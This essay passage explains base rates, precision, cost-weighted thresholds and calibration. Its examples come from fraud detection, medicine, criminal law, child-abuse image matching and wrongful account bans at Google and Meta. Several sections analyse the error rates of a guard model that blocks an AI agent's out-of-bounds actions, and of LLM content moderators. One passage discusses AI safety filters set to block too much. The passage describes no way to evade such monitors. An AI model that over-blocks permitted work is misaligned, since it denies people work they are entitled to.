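With f at 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block is 18% over 50 checked calls, 55% over 200 and 98% over 1,000. False blocks are therefore likely to be routine for an agent that works for hours.

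The errors are almost certainly not independent, though. If a guard misclassifies a company's own file server as external, it will probably block every upload to that server. After a block, the agent often tries a variation of the same call, which the guard may well block too. The average is still 0.8 false blocks per 200 calls, but they are concentrated in fewer sessions. Across 1,000 sessions of 200 calls each, 800 independent false blocks would affect about 550 sessions. If the same 800 came in groups of eight, they would affect only 100.

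One company's experience fits the lower figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, whether right or wrong. Errors bunched in the same sessions could explain this, but so could short sessions. If errors are independent, a session with only about 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of a false block.

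### The same detector in different hands

Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure from one setting can be badly misleading in another. Researchers often test detectors on data with a far higher share of harmful cases than real life. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall when harm is rare, but warns that both can mislead if the test data inflate the share of harmful cases. Anthropic's guard would have a precision of 99.5% on a test set that was half harmful, but the same error rates give 17% when 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful.

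The BBVA fraud model had a precision of 41% on a sample in which 2.3% of transactions were fraudulent. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 30, meaning that the model was about 30 times as likely to flag a fraudulent transaction as a legitimate one. At the 0.014% fraud rate in the bank's full records, the same ratio gives a precision of about 0.4%, or one real fraud in about 240 flags. This assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they may change because transactions on cards with no history of fraud may be easier for the model to classify as legitimate.

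The false positive rate is also an average over people whose individual rates may be very different. Suppose a company has 95 ordinary developers and 5 administrators. The administrators spend their days deleting files, changing permissions and restarting servers, which is normal for their job but resembles sabotage. The table is based on everyone making the same number of calls, 1 action in 1,000 being out of bounds in both groups, and a recall of 83%.

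| | Developers | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Average false blocks per 200 calls | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 29% | 2% |

The company's overall false positive rate is still 0.4%. But the administrators, who make up 5% of the staff, get slightly more than half of the false blocks, and a block on one of them is very weak evidence of harm. A published average would hide this from both the company and the administrators.

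Errors concentrate in much the same way in practice. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security team at a US supercomputing centre, which received 14.4 million network alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. At least 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly matched its rule but the event had a legitimate explanation. Three causes produced about 94% of these. Outside specialists hired to test the centre's defences set off 2.7 million, mostly in early 2022 while looking for a single software flaw. Logging failures and similar notices accounted for 2.6 million, and websites that the centre hosted for partner organisations accounted for 1.4 million.

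True alarms were also clustered. Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, were linked to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single break-in. Another 27% recorded failed attacks. The precision of these alerts was therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as harm, or at least 27% if failed attacks count too.

### Harm that no alarm records

A designer needs the base rate to work out precision in advance, and cannot get it from the alarms alone. Suppose a guard blocks 100 of 20,000 actions and a reviewer finds that 20 of the blocks were right. The agent attempted about 24 harmful actions if the guard's recall is 83%, but 100 if its recall is 20%. A reviewer who looks only at blocked actions cannot tell which is the case.

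At the supercomputing centre, Yang, Chen and colleagues could match alerts against detailed reports on 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022. The network alerts could not have revealed four of them, which were discovered by account owners or other staff and tools. A team that relied only on its alerts would have counted seven attacks. Even after a long manual review, 24% of the alerts from the later period had no clear explanation, so some of those may also have been attacks.

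Reviewers can check a random sample of unflagged cases, but when harm is rare the sample must be very large. At Axelsson's base rate, they would have to examine about 50,000 events to expect to find one attack, and would then have to recognise it. Missed harm is also hard to include in test sets. Anthropic took its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the 83% recall doesn't cover dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Blocking can also remove the evidence needed to check an alarm. A declined payment never appears on a statement for the customer to dispute, so unless the customer calls, the bank may not learn whether it stopped a thief.

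### Do people neglect base rates?

Someone who sees a false positive rate of 0.4% can easily make the mistake of concluding that 99.6% of the blocks are right. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the base-rate fallacy, or base-rate neglect. It means judging a case by the test result while giving too little weight to how common the condition is.

Doctors often make this mistake. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them physicians. One question was about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the chance of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. The median answer was 95%, which is what one gets by subtracting the 5% from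 100% and ignoring how rare the disease is.

With realistic patients, however, much of the error came from misjudging the base rate rather than ignoring it. Asked about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, the practitioners put her chance of breast cancer before any test at 5%, when the evidence suggests 0.2% to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram they said 50%, when the evidence suggests 3% to 9%. The 414 doctors surveyed in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* started even higher, at 10%. Doctors who start from 5% or 10% would greatly overestimate the chance of cancer after a positive test even if they applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

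*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when they read probabilities and 24% when they read counts, such as "10 out of 1,000". In the paper's own study, many people who were given counts converted them back into probabilities and then got the answer wrong. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2020), people learned slowly, and their learning was still only partial after 200 rounds of feedback.

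In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) reviewed the research on base-rate neglect and argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree. He found that they rely on them more when they have learned them from experience or see them as frequencies. He also objected to judging people's answers by applying Bayes' theorem mechanically, because real base rates are often ambiguous and unstable. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), agreed with much of this but defended both the laboratory research and the Bayesian standard.

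Koehler is probably right that complete neglect is uncommon, but the doctors were given the base rate and their median answer was still 95% when the correct answer was 2%. His point about unstable base rates applies strongly to fraud and computer attacks, where harm comes in waves. That is a good reason to calculate precision for several plausible base rates rather than leave the base rate out.

Specialists can overlook the base rate too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. The detector produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they only later traced the excess to the base rate.

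### Acting on a weak alarm

Those researchers still argued that it is better to have human analysts sift through extra false positives than to miss real attacks. Alarms can carry a lot of information even when most of them are false. A block by Anthropic's guard raises the probability that an action is out of bounds from 0.1% to 17%. In Axelsson's worst case, the detector raises 102 alarms a day, but that still narrows 100,000 events to a list that one person could conceivably read, and both attacks are on it.

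A 2% chance of harm can easily justify a minor response, such as a second look, even though it would hardly justify freezing an account. Most women with a positive mammogram do not have cancer, but the result is still useful because the usual next step is another test.

Responses that take little effort can still cause problems later, because people who tire of false alarms change the system to produce fewer of them. They usually add an exclusion, an instruction not to raise the alarm in particular circumstances. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Each exclusion may have been sensible when it was written, but an attacker with no special privileges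 could satisfy 64% of those that depend on a file's path just by choosing the right file name.

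## Setting the threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

How strong an alarm must be before a system acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, given everything the system knows about it. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Doing nothing costs p × C_FN on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

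(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of this rule in machine learning. Medicine had a version earlier. The doctors Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea there independently, according to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

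Elkan's full version also allows for the costs of correct decisions. C_FP then means the extra cost of acting on a harmless case instead of leaving it alone, and C_FN the extra cost of leaving a harmful case alone instead of acting. This matters when acting would not help much. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that if a disease has no effective treatment, a missed diagnosis may cost little more than a correct one. In that case, C_FN is small even if the disease is severe.

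### Three actions and their thresholds

| Action | Cost if the case is harmless | Cost of not acting if it is harmful | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a $50 payment | $10 | $50 | 0.17 |
| Close the account on the same evidence | $2,000 | $50 | 0.98 |
| Block a request that might lead to a catastrophe | $1 | $10 million | 1 in 10 million |

In the first case, the bank should decline a payment that has an 80% chance of being legitimate. Elkan makes the same point about large card payments. The threshold can differ between transactions because larger payments put more money at risk.

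Closing the account harms an honest customer 200 times as much as declining the payment, so it needs much stronger evidence. The 0.98 threshold applies only if the bank must choose between closing the account and doing nothing. If it can also decline the payment, it should never close the account to save $50, because declining saves the same $50 and harms an honest customer less.

Closing makes sense only if it prevents harm that declining would not. Suppose it would stop a further $2,000 of theft. Compared with declining, closing adds $1,990 of harm if the customer is honest and saves $2,000 if a thief has the card, so the threshold falls to about 0.50. A more forceful action needs more evidence unless the harm it prevents grows too. In the catastrophe case, the harm prevented is enormous and the action is mild, so almost any suspicion justifies acting.

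### Adding the base rate

In terms of odds, the rule is to act when the odds of harm exceed C_FP / C_FN. The odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the evidence has to be at least this strong:

likelihood ratio needed = (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b

At a base rate of 1%, declining the $50 payment requires evidence that is about 20 times as likely to come from a thief as from an honest customer. Closing the account instead of doing nothing requires a likelihood ratio of 3,960. If 1 request in a million leads to the catastrophe, the required ratio is 0.1. The system should then block requests by default and allow one only if the evidence reduces the odds of harm by at least a factor of ten.

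The base rate affects how much evidence a case needs to reach the probability threshold, and therefore where to set the cut-off on a detector's raw score, but it does not change the probability threshold itself.

### The ROC curve

Detectors make errors because the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises eye pressure. In the paper's example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes.

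A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. Very strict thresholds are at the bottom left, where the detector flags almost nothing, and very lenient ones are at the top right, where it flags almost everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line, while a good detector's curve bends towards the top left corner.

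The area under the curve measures how well the detector separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Kaivanto and Steel use a hypothetical detector whose scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores centre on 0 for harmless inputs and on 2 for harmful ones.

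| Threshold score | False positive rate | Recall | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 20 |
| 1.65 | 5% | 64% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 1 |
| −0.5 | 69% | 99% | 0.05 |

The slope of the ROC curve at a given threshold is the likelihood ratio of a case with exactly that score. It is also the recall gained per extra percentage point of false positives when the threshold is lowered slightly. That gain is about 20 points near a threshold of 2.5, but only a twentieth of a point near −0.5. The designer should lower the threshold until the slope falls to the likelihood ratio needed to justify action. Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954.

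For the $50 payments, the ratio needed is about 20, so the best threshold for this detector is 2.5. At that threshold, the bank would catch 31% of thefts and decline 0.6% of honest payments, and about a third of declined payments would be thefts. That share is higher than the 17% probability needed to decline a payment because most declined payments are more suspicious than the minimum. With the same detector, a bank that could only close accounts or do nothing would act on fewer than 1 theft in 1,000.

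Kaivanto and Steel calculate how the base rate changes the best threshold for a tuberculosis test. They take a published estimate that a missed case costs 400 times as much as a false alarm, and assume the same costs and the same fairly weak test in three places. In the United States, where they put the base rate at 0.05%, the best threshold flags about 2% of healthy people and catches 14% of cases. In Romania, at 0.12%, the figures are 10% and 40%. In Zambia's Lusaka province, at 0.87%, they are 78% and 96%. The best false positive rate in Lusaka is almost 50 times the American one.

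The same reasoning helps in choosing between detectors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%. Hu recommends OLMo when at most 5% of content is harmful, but on the reported figures it is never the cheapest option, because whenever OLMo costs less than flagging nothing, Qwen costs less than OLMo. For example, if 5% of content is harmful and each error costs 1 unit, the average cost per item is 0.12 units with OLMo, 0.18 with Qwen and 0.05 if nothing is flagged.

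### Fixing one error rate instead

Many organisations cannot put a number on the cost of either error but know how many false alarms they will accept. They can set a limit on one error rate and make the other as low as possible, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, describe it as a natural choice when people have a set tolerance for one kind of error. Swets and colleagues also suggest it when anything above a certain false positive rate is intolerable. The designer finds the limit on the horizontal axis of the ROC curve and reads off the recall. For the imaginary detector, a 5% limit gives a threshold of 1.65 and a recall of 64%.

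The Neyman-Pearson threshold does not change with the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) compares it with a threshold that minimises the total number of errors, using the same two bell curves. When harmful cases become twice as common as harmless ones, the error-minimising threshold falls from 1 to 0.65, and its false positive rate rises from 16% to 26%. The false positive rate with the Neyman-Pearson threshold remains at 5%.

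That stability is valuable to someone who has promised customers a low rate of wrong refusals, but it can hide a poor trade-off when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a 5% limit means that about 89% of flags are wrong. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it. The 5% limit makes sense only if a missed theft costs about 27 times as much as a wrong refusal. If the base rate fell to 0.1%, the same limit would be justified only by a ratio of about 270, even though nobody's view of the costs had changed.

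A threshold that keeps false positives at or below 5% in a sample can still have a true false positive rate above 5%. Tong and colleagues tried the obvious method, choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit in the sample, on 1,000 simulated data sets. The true rate was above 5% in about half of them. This method puts the sample's rate as close to the limit as possible, so even a small sampling error can leave the true rate above it.

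A designer can hold back some harmless cases from training and use their scores to set a stricter threshold. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of harmless cases will be flagged, the designer needs at least 59 held-back cases. With exactly 59, the threshold must be set at their highest score, but with more cases it can be less strict. A limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases for the same confidence. The guarantee holds only if future harmless cases resemble those in the sample.

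### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost formula needs a probability, but many detectors produce scores that look like probabilities and aren't. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often cases are actually harmful, so that about 20% of the cases it scores at 0.2 are harmful. Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, a fraud detector that gave every payment a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help decide which payments to block.

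A detector can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this in tests of guard models. Qwen3Guard was among the best at separating safe from unsafe content, but its confidence scores were less reliable, and it made substantially more errors at over 90% confidence than the best-calibrated guard.

All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each score's odds by a constant T that is fitted on labelled examples:

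log(new odds) = log(old odds) / T

The fitted values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Llama, it lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.62, so a post with that score no longer qualifies for an action with a threshold of 0.98. But temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so a system that acts at 0.5 makes the same mistakes afterwards, and Llama still flagged 85% of harmless content.

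Designers can also skip the formula and try many thresholds on labelled cases to find the one with the lowest total cost. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), an early study of automatic filters for bad edits, did this because nobody knew what a false positive cost. It set the cost of a missed act of vandalism at 1 and varied the cost of a false positive from 1 to 50. The best threshold in practice was always higher than the one from the formula, as one would expect if the scores were too high. When a false positive cost more than 30, the best policy was to flag nothing.

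Most systems don't need perfect calibration. A system with a single threshold of 0.17 only needs cases scoring above 0.17 to have more than a 17% chance of harm and cases scoring below it to have less. Flores and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on calibration in the range where decisions could change. That range is wider if costs or base rates are uncertain.

### How a threshold goes stale

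Even a calibrated detector becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in odds. If the base rate moves from b to b′, then

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose a bank calibrated its detector when 1% of payments were fraudulent, and fraud then falls to 0.1%. A payment that scores 0.17 now has only about a 2% chance of being fraudulent, but the bank still declines it. If fraud rises to 5% instead, a payment that scores 0.05 has about a 22% chance of being fraudulent, but the bank still approves it.

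Moving from a test set to real use has the same effect. Half of Hu's items were harmful, so Llama's score of 0.62, corrected from 0.99, applies only where half of all content is harmful. On a site where 1% is harmful, the same post would have about a 1.7% chance of being harmful.

Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful cases has changed, and that harmful and harmless cases each look the way they did before. Flores and colleagues argue that this assumption suits many medical problems, because a disease tends to produce the same symptoms however common it is. It suits fraud less well, because thieves change their methods and honest customers can start shopping at new hours or in new countries. The old scores then mean something different, and the bank needs newly labelled cases to work out what they mean now. Those cases are hard to collect because a declined payment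 leaves little evidence of who made it.

### Who sets the costs and who pays them

The costs don't have to be in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, and the formula uses only the ratio of the two costs. But someone still has to compare unlike things, such as a stolen $50 and three hours without access to a bank account, and the comparison can leave out a lot. In a cost study of lead poisoning that Kaivanto and Steel cite, a missed case cost $6,159, most of it indirect. A false positive cost $168, all of it in direct medical costs, so the estimate left out the family's worry.

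Defenders of the formula can reply that every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. Anyone who sets the threshold at 0.98 is treating a false positive as 49 times as bad as a false negative. Stating the ratio at least lets other people object to it. If people can't agree on one ratio, a designer can try a range of them, as the Wikipedia study did, and see whether the decision changes.

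Whoever sets the threshold often doesn't bear the full cost of both errors. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank $50, while wrongly declining a payment costs the bank $10 and a stranded traveller another $190. If the bank counts only its own losses, it declines payments with more than a 17% chance of fraud. If it also counted the traveller's loss, the threshold would rise to 80%. Declining a payment between those two thresholds saves the bank money on average, but costs customers more than the bank saves.

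CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes algorithms that help decide whom to put on a watch list or a no-fly list. The scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so officials must choose a threshold. Travellers they wrongly list cannot switch to another system the way a bank's customers can change banks.

Kaivanto and Steel suggest working back from an existing threshold to see whose costs it reflects. A medical threshold might reflect those of the patient, the doctor, the hospital or the insurer. The published tuberculosis estimate came from physicians, who considered, among other things, their own self-esteem, reputation and professional fee. Kaivanto and Steel also note that tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. Testing prisoners with the general threshold misses cases that a better-placed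 one would catch, which amounts to giving prisoners' lives less weight.

The formula gives a sensible answer if it includes the costs to everyone affected. But a bank has little reason to include losses it will never pay, so an outside body, such as a regulator or a court, may have to make it do so. Asking the public would not easily solve this. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 12,000 people and found that most Americans consider false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, while a sizeable minority consider false acquittals worse. Most respondents probably do not expect to be falsely accused, so a public vote on how to weigh the two errors could still leave the costs with a group that has little say.

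### When the assumed harm is enormous

As the catastrophe example shows, a large enough assumed harm can justify blocking nearly everything. If a catastrophe costs $10 million and blocking a harmless request costs $1, the break-even threshold for blocking is a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe. But if the true probability is 1 in a billion, blocking costs harmless users $1 billion for each $10 million catastrophe it prevents.

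These two situations are hard to tell apart. Checking whether a detector is calibrated at a probability of 1 in 10 million would take many millions of labelled cases, and the catastrophe may never have happened before. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that cost-based thresholds become unreliable when probabilities are poorly calibrated, and recommends letting the system decline to decide.

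Defenders of a low threshold argue that it is correct if the harm is as large as claimed and the block does as little damage as claimed. Some AI developers have set safety filters to block too much for this reason. Doing nothing because a probability is hard to measure amounts to guessing that it is zero. I find this argument persuasive only when the developer defends every number, including how much the block would help.

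C_FN should count only the harm that the block averts, which may be much smaller than the harm itself. If a blocked user can usually get the same help elsewhere, and the block averts only 1 catastrophe in 1,000, then C_FN is $10,000 and the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000. The $1 cost of a wrong block needs the same scrutiny, since some of the harmless requests may come from people doing valuable work.

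### Wrongs that should not be traded

Some people would refuse to trade one kind of error against the other when a false positive would seriously wrong someone. An innocent person in prison has a complaint that no benefit to other people can answer, and criminal law seems to reflect this. The US Supreme Court has often quoted the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*.

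If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, as Blackstone's remark might suggest, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. The number of guilty people freed for each innocent person convicted would still depend on how accurate the courts were and what share of defendants were guilty. Courts as accurate as the imaginary detector, using a 91% threshold, would free about 36 guilty people for each innocent one convicted if half of all defendants were guilty, and about 11 if 90% were. In *Burden of Proof*, the law professor Louis Kaplow calls fixed ratios like Blackstone's confused. He compares them to a rule about how many healthy patients should suffer side effects for each sick one who goes untreated. A sensible doctor would weigh how likely the illness is, how much the treatment helps and how much harm it does.

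Courts do not adjust their standard of proof in this way. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the same standard applies to war crimes and petty theft. Freeing a war criminal is surely worse than freeing a shoplifter, but a wrongful conviction for war crimes is also much worse than one for shoplifting. If both errors get worse in the same proportion, the cost formula gives the same threshold, though it would be a remarkable coincidence if this held for every crime. A fixed standard may have other advantages, such as being harder for a prosecutor to argue down when the alleged crime is frightening.

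Legal scholarship also shows that major policy proposals can be based on poor estimates. *Reducing Error* (2018) criticises the work of Larry Laudan, who estimated error rates in criminal justice from what the article calls "admittedly meager data". Laudan concluded that false acquittals were the bigger problem and called for locking up many more people for much longer, at least for violent crimes.

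People who favor weighing the harms of both errors have a strong reply to the absolute view. Any standard short of certainty will convict some innocent people, so a society that punishes anyone accepts some wrongful convictions. Strict standards may also protect innocent people less than they seem to. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that Blackstone's principle changes how the whole system behaves and could leave innocent defendants worse off.

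A position between the two treats protection from a serious wrong as a limit and weighs costs only within it. The Neyman-Pearson approach does this for false positives. A bank could limit wrongful account closures to 1 in 10,000 honest customers and catch as many thieves as it can within that limit. Out of a million honest customers, up to 100 could still lose their accounts, but the bank could not justify exceeding that limit just because fraud had become more expensive.

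## False matches in content moderation

Companies that host posts, photos and messages check them for harmful content in several ways, and the kinds of false positives depend on the method. The simplest method is a list of banned words. In April 1996, a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Such errors are still called the Scunthorpe problem.

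A filter that matches only whole words would allow "Scunthorpe", but it would miss an obscene word joined to another word. It also can't distinguish a programmer's use of "kill" to mean ending a process from a threat to kill someone.

### Matching known images

To find copies of known child abuse images, platforms use hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that software computes from a file and compares with the fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as abusive. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) describes two types. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so changing one pixel defeats it. A perceptual hash changes little when someone crops, resizes or filters a picture. It therefore catches altered copies too, but two different pictures can occasionally have hashes close enough to match. (People can also create such pairs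 on purpose.)

Accidental matches seem to be extremely rare. The most widely used perceptual hash is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The Commission puts its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, citing 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop it. Microsoft reported processing 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identifying just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about 2.7 in a million. If PhotoDNA checked that many items each year at that error rate, it would produce about one false match every five years. Hash matching can therefore have high precision even when very few of the items checked are abuse material.

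In 2024, Google's reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items (0.54%) that its hash matching had flagged in the EU. This rate is much higher than the PhotoDNA estimate, but the two don't conflict, because Google's is a share of flagged items and the PhotoDNA estimate is a share of everything checked.

A match can also be technically perfect and still wrong, because people decide what goes on the list. In December 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British watchdog, blacklisted a Wikipedia page showing the cover of a 1976 rock album, which pictured a nude child. Filters using the list matched web addresses, but hash matching has the same problem. Whether the block was a false positive depended on a legal judgement about the picture, so better matching would not have changed the result.

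### Classifiers and written rules

A new image has no hash in any database, so platforms need a classifier to find it. Thorn, a group that makes detection tools, says its classifier can reach a precision of 99% with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the test images were abusive, far more than a platform would normally see. If the same classifier checked Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, it would flag about 9.6 million harmless ones, roughly 370 for every abusive item that Microsoft found. The true base rate is higher than Microsoft's figure because that figure leaves out whatever its tools missed. But even with ten times as much abuse, precision would be below 3%.

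A company can set a stricter threshold or have people check flagged content. Google said that in 2023 its staff reviewed all suspected new abuse images before reporting them.

Classifiers that scan text for grooming, an adult's attempt to draw a child into sexual contact, make more mistakes. At the French social app Yubo, moderators took no action in 20% of the cases flagged in 2023 and 13% in 2024.

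Some false positives begin with the people who label the training examples. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined several widely used collections of tweets and found that labellers tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. Labellers who were told which dialect a tweet was in were less likely to call it offensive.

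Labelling errors are harder to fix than an ordinary shortcut. If a labeller wrongly marks a friendly tweet as offensive, a classifier that flags it is scored as correct. More examples with the same kind of label would reinforce the mistake, and the published error rate would not count it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that newer language models can have a related problem with the names of groups.

The most recent method is to have a language model apply the platform's written rules. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described training language models on its rules and said they were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It has since credited them with finding more of the nudity its older systems missed.

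These models can use the rest of a sentence to interpret "kill", but their decisions reproduce any flaw in the rules. If a policy bans all pictures of naked children and makes no exception for medical ones, a model that follows it perfectly will flag a photo taken for a doctor. If the policy did make an exception, the model would still need information about why someone took the photo.

### The fathers Google reported

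In February 2021, Google disabled the account of a California father named Mark, who had photographed his toddler's genitals so a doctor could assess an infection. Google told him he had "harmful content" that might be illegal, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. The company also reported him to the authorities without telling him. The New York Times made the case public in August 2022.

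Mark had taken the pictures himself, so they would not have been in any database of known images, and a classifier almost certainly flagged them. Google's staff then looked through his whole collection of family photos, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They also flagged a video he had made, according to the New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Mark appealed, but a few days later Google refused to restore the account, without further explanation.

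The San Francisco police investigated for nearly ten months and concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent Google documents showing that the police had cleared him, but the company would not restore his account. He lost his Google phone plan and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including those of his son's first years.

The day after Mark's troubles began, much the same thing happened to a father in Houston named Cassio, who had taken photos at a paediatrician's request. His phone backed them up to Google automatically. The Houston police cleared him too.

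In both cases, the flagged pictures did show a naked child, but the fathers had taken them because a doctor asked for them. A human reviewer who sees only the pictures has no more context than the classifier, so a second opinion adds little. The police could find out why the fathers had taken the photos, but by then Google had disabled their accounts.

Nobody outside Google knows how common such cases are. The company filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If 1 in 1,000 of those accounts belonged to an innocent person, more than 270 innocent people lost their accounts that year. Google says it tries to minimise the risk of wrong suspensions (Jasper, 2022, *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*).

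### Wrongful bans on Instagram and Facebook

Similar accusations spread to Meta's platforms in 2025. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, and more than 500 contacted the BBC. Many had received notices accusing them of breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation.

In May, Instagram banned a former teacher in London whom the BBC calls Ryan. He appealed, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He told the BBC he was afraid the police would come to his door.

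Most of these people never learned what had triggered their bans. A 21-year-old in Texas wondered whether the cause was a photo of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. A children's intensive-care nurse in California lost her account on July 2, according to a local news report in the AI Incident Database, and could not reach anyone at Meta.

Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. The chair of a South Korean parliamentary committee said the company had acknowledged that it might have wrongly suspended accounts in the country, according to Arise TV's *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations*.

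Meta tightened its rules that summer. Schneider (2025) noted on July 18, in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, that the company could now disable an account because its owner had liked or saved abusive material. The earlier guidelines had mentioned only restricting some features. A wider trigger with a harsher penalty would probably produce more serious mistakes. But Ryan and the nurse lost their accounts before the new wording appeared, so it can't explain their bans unless Meta had already changed its practice.

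Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. The company also said that its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions, would for the first time examine how it disables accounts.

Meta was also under pressure over harmful content it had missed. In July 2026, after a BBC report on Instagram ads in India that exploited children, Meta said it had removed 36 million pieces of exploitative content and 4 million accounts worldwide in a year, according to The Wire's *Meta says it removed 160000 advertiser accounts in India* (2026). If 1% of those account removals were wrong, that would be 40,000 accounts. Meta's published precision figures cover content, so they don't measure how many of its account bans are mistakes.

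### Meta's error rates

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would act less often against minor violations because it was making too many mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong, excluding actions against large spam attacks.

Meta turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before removing content. For less severe violations, it more often waited for a user to complain before acting. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025.

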